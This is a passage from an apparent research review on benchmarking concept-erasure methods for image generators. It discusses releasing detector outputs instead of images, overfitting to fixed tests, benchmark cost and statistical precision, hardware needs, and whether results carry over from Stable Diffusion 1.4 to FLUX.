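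Releasing the images is harder when they show nudity or real people. The Genμ organizers published only prompts, for ethical and legal reasons. Researchers can partly solve this problem by publishing the detector's raw output for every image, including each body part detected and its confidence score. Others could then change the threshold or the label set without seeing the images. To try a different detector, they would still need the images, perhaps through restricted access, or the edited model, prompts and seeds to regenerate them.

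### Objections to standard tests

Researchers may tune their methods to a fixed test, even unintentionally. Suppose a team tries ten settings, each with a true failure rate of 10%, tests each on 100 independent pictures and reports the best result. Chance alone will lower the reported rate to about 5%. Keeping the test concepts and prompts hidden would remove most of this advantage. Using a separate practice set, like the validation celebrities that Chatthee and colleagues used, removes some of it. The organizers of a hidden test would have to replace it from time to time and rerun older methods on the new version to keep scores from different years comparable.

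Another objection is that different uses need different measures, and no choice of $\alpha$ suits them all. This is a good argument against a single official ranking but a weak one against shared prompts and full reporting, since users could apply their own weights to the same published measures.

The cost of running a benchmark is a more practical problem. Moon and colleagues use 16,000 prompts per concept in HUB, while Fuchi and Takagi spent about $30 on outside models for all of EraseEval. Much of HUB's precision is unnecessary for ranking methods. If a method fails 10% of the time, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points with 10,000 independent pictures and 0.95 with 1,000. A benchmark could therefore use a tenth of the prompts, still separate methods that are five percentage points apart, and spend the savings on more concepts, where EraseEval is weakest.

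The equipment doesn't have to be expensive either. Eval-Learn lists about 5 GB of graphics memory for methods that only intervene during generation and 10 to 16 GB for methods that require training. The default tests, with 500 I2P prompts and 1,000 COCO captions, would take about an hour for each edited model at the 2.5 seconds per image that Wei and colleagues measured.

The hardest objection to answer is that results on old models such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 may not apply to newer generators such as FLUX. ESD damaged related concepts far more on FLUX than on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Mansi and colleagues plan to add Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, but don't mention FLUX. A benchmark could keep version 1.4 for comparison with earlier papers and also require at least one recent model. Each added model would need new baseline scores, a check that the prompts produce the target concept, and adapted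 code for some methods.
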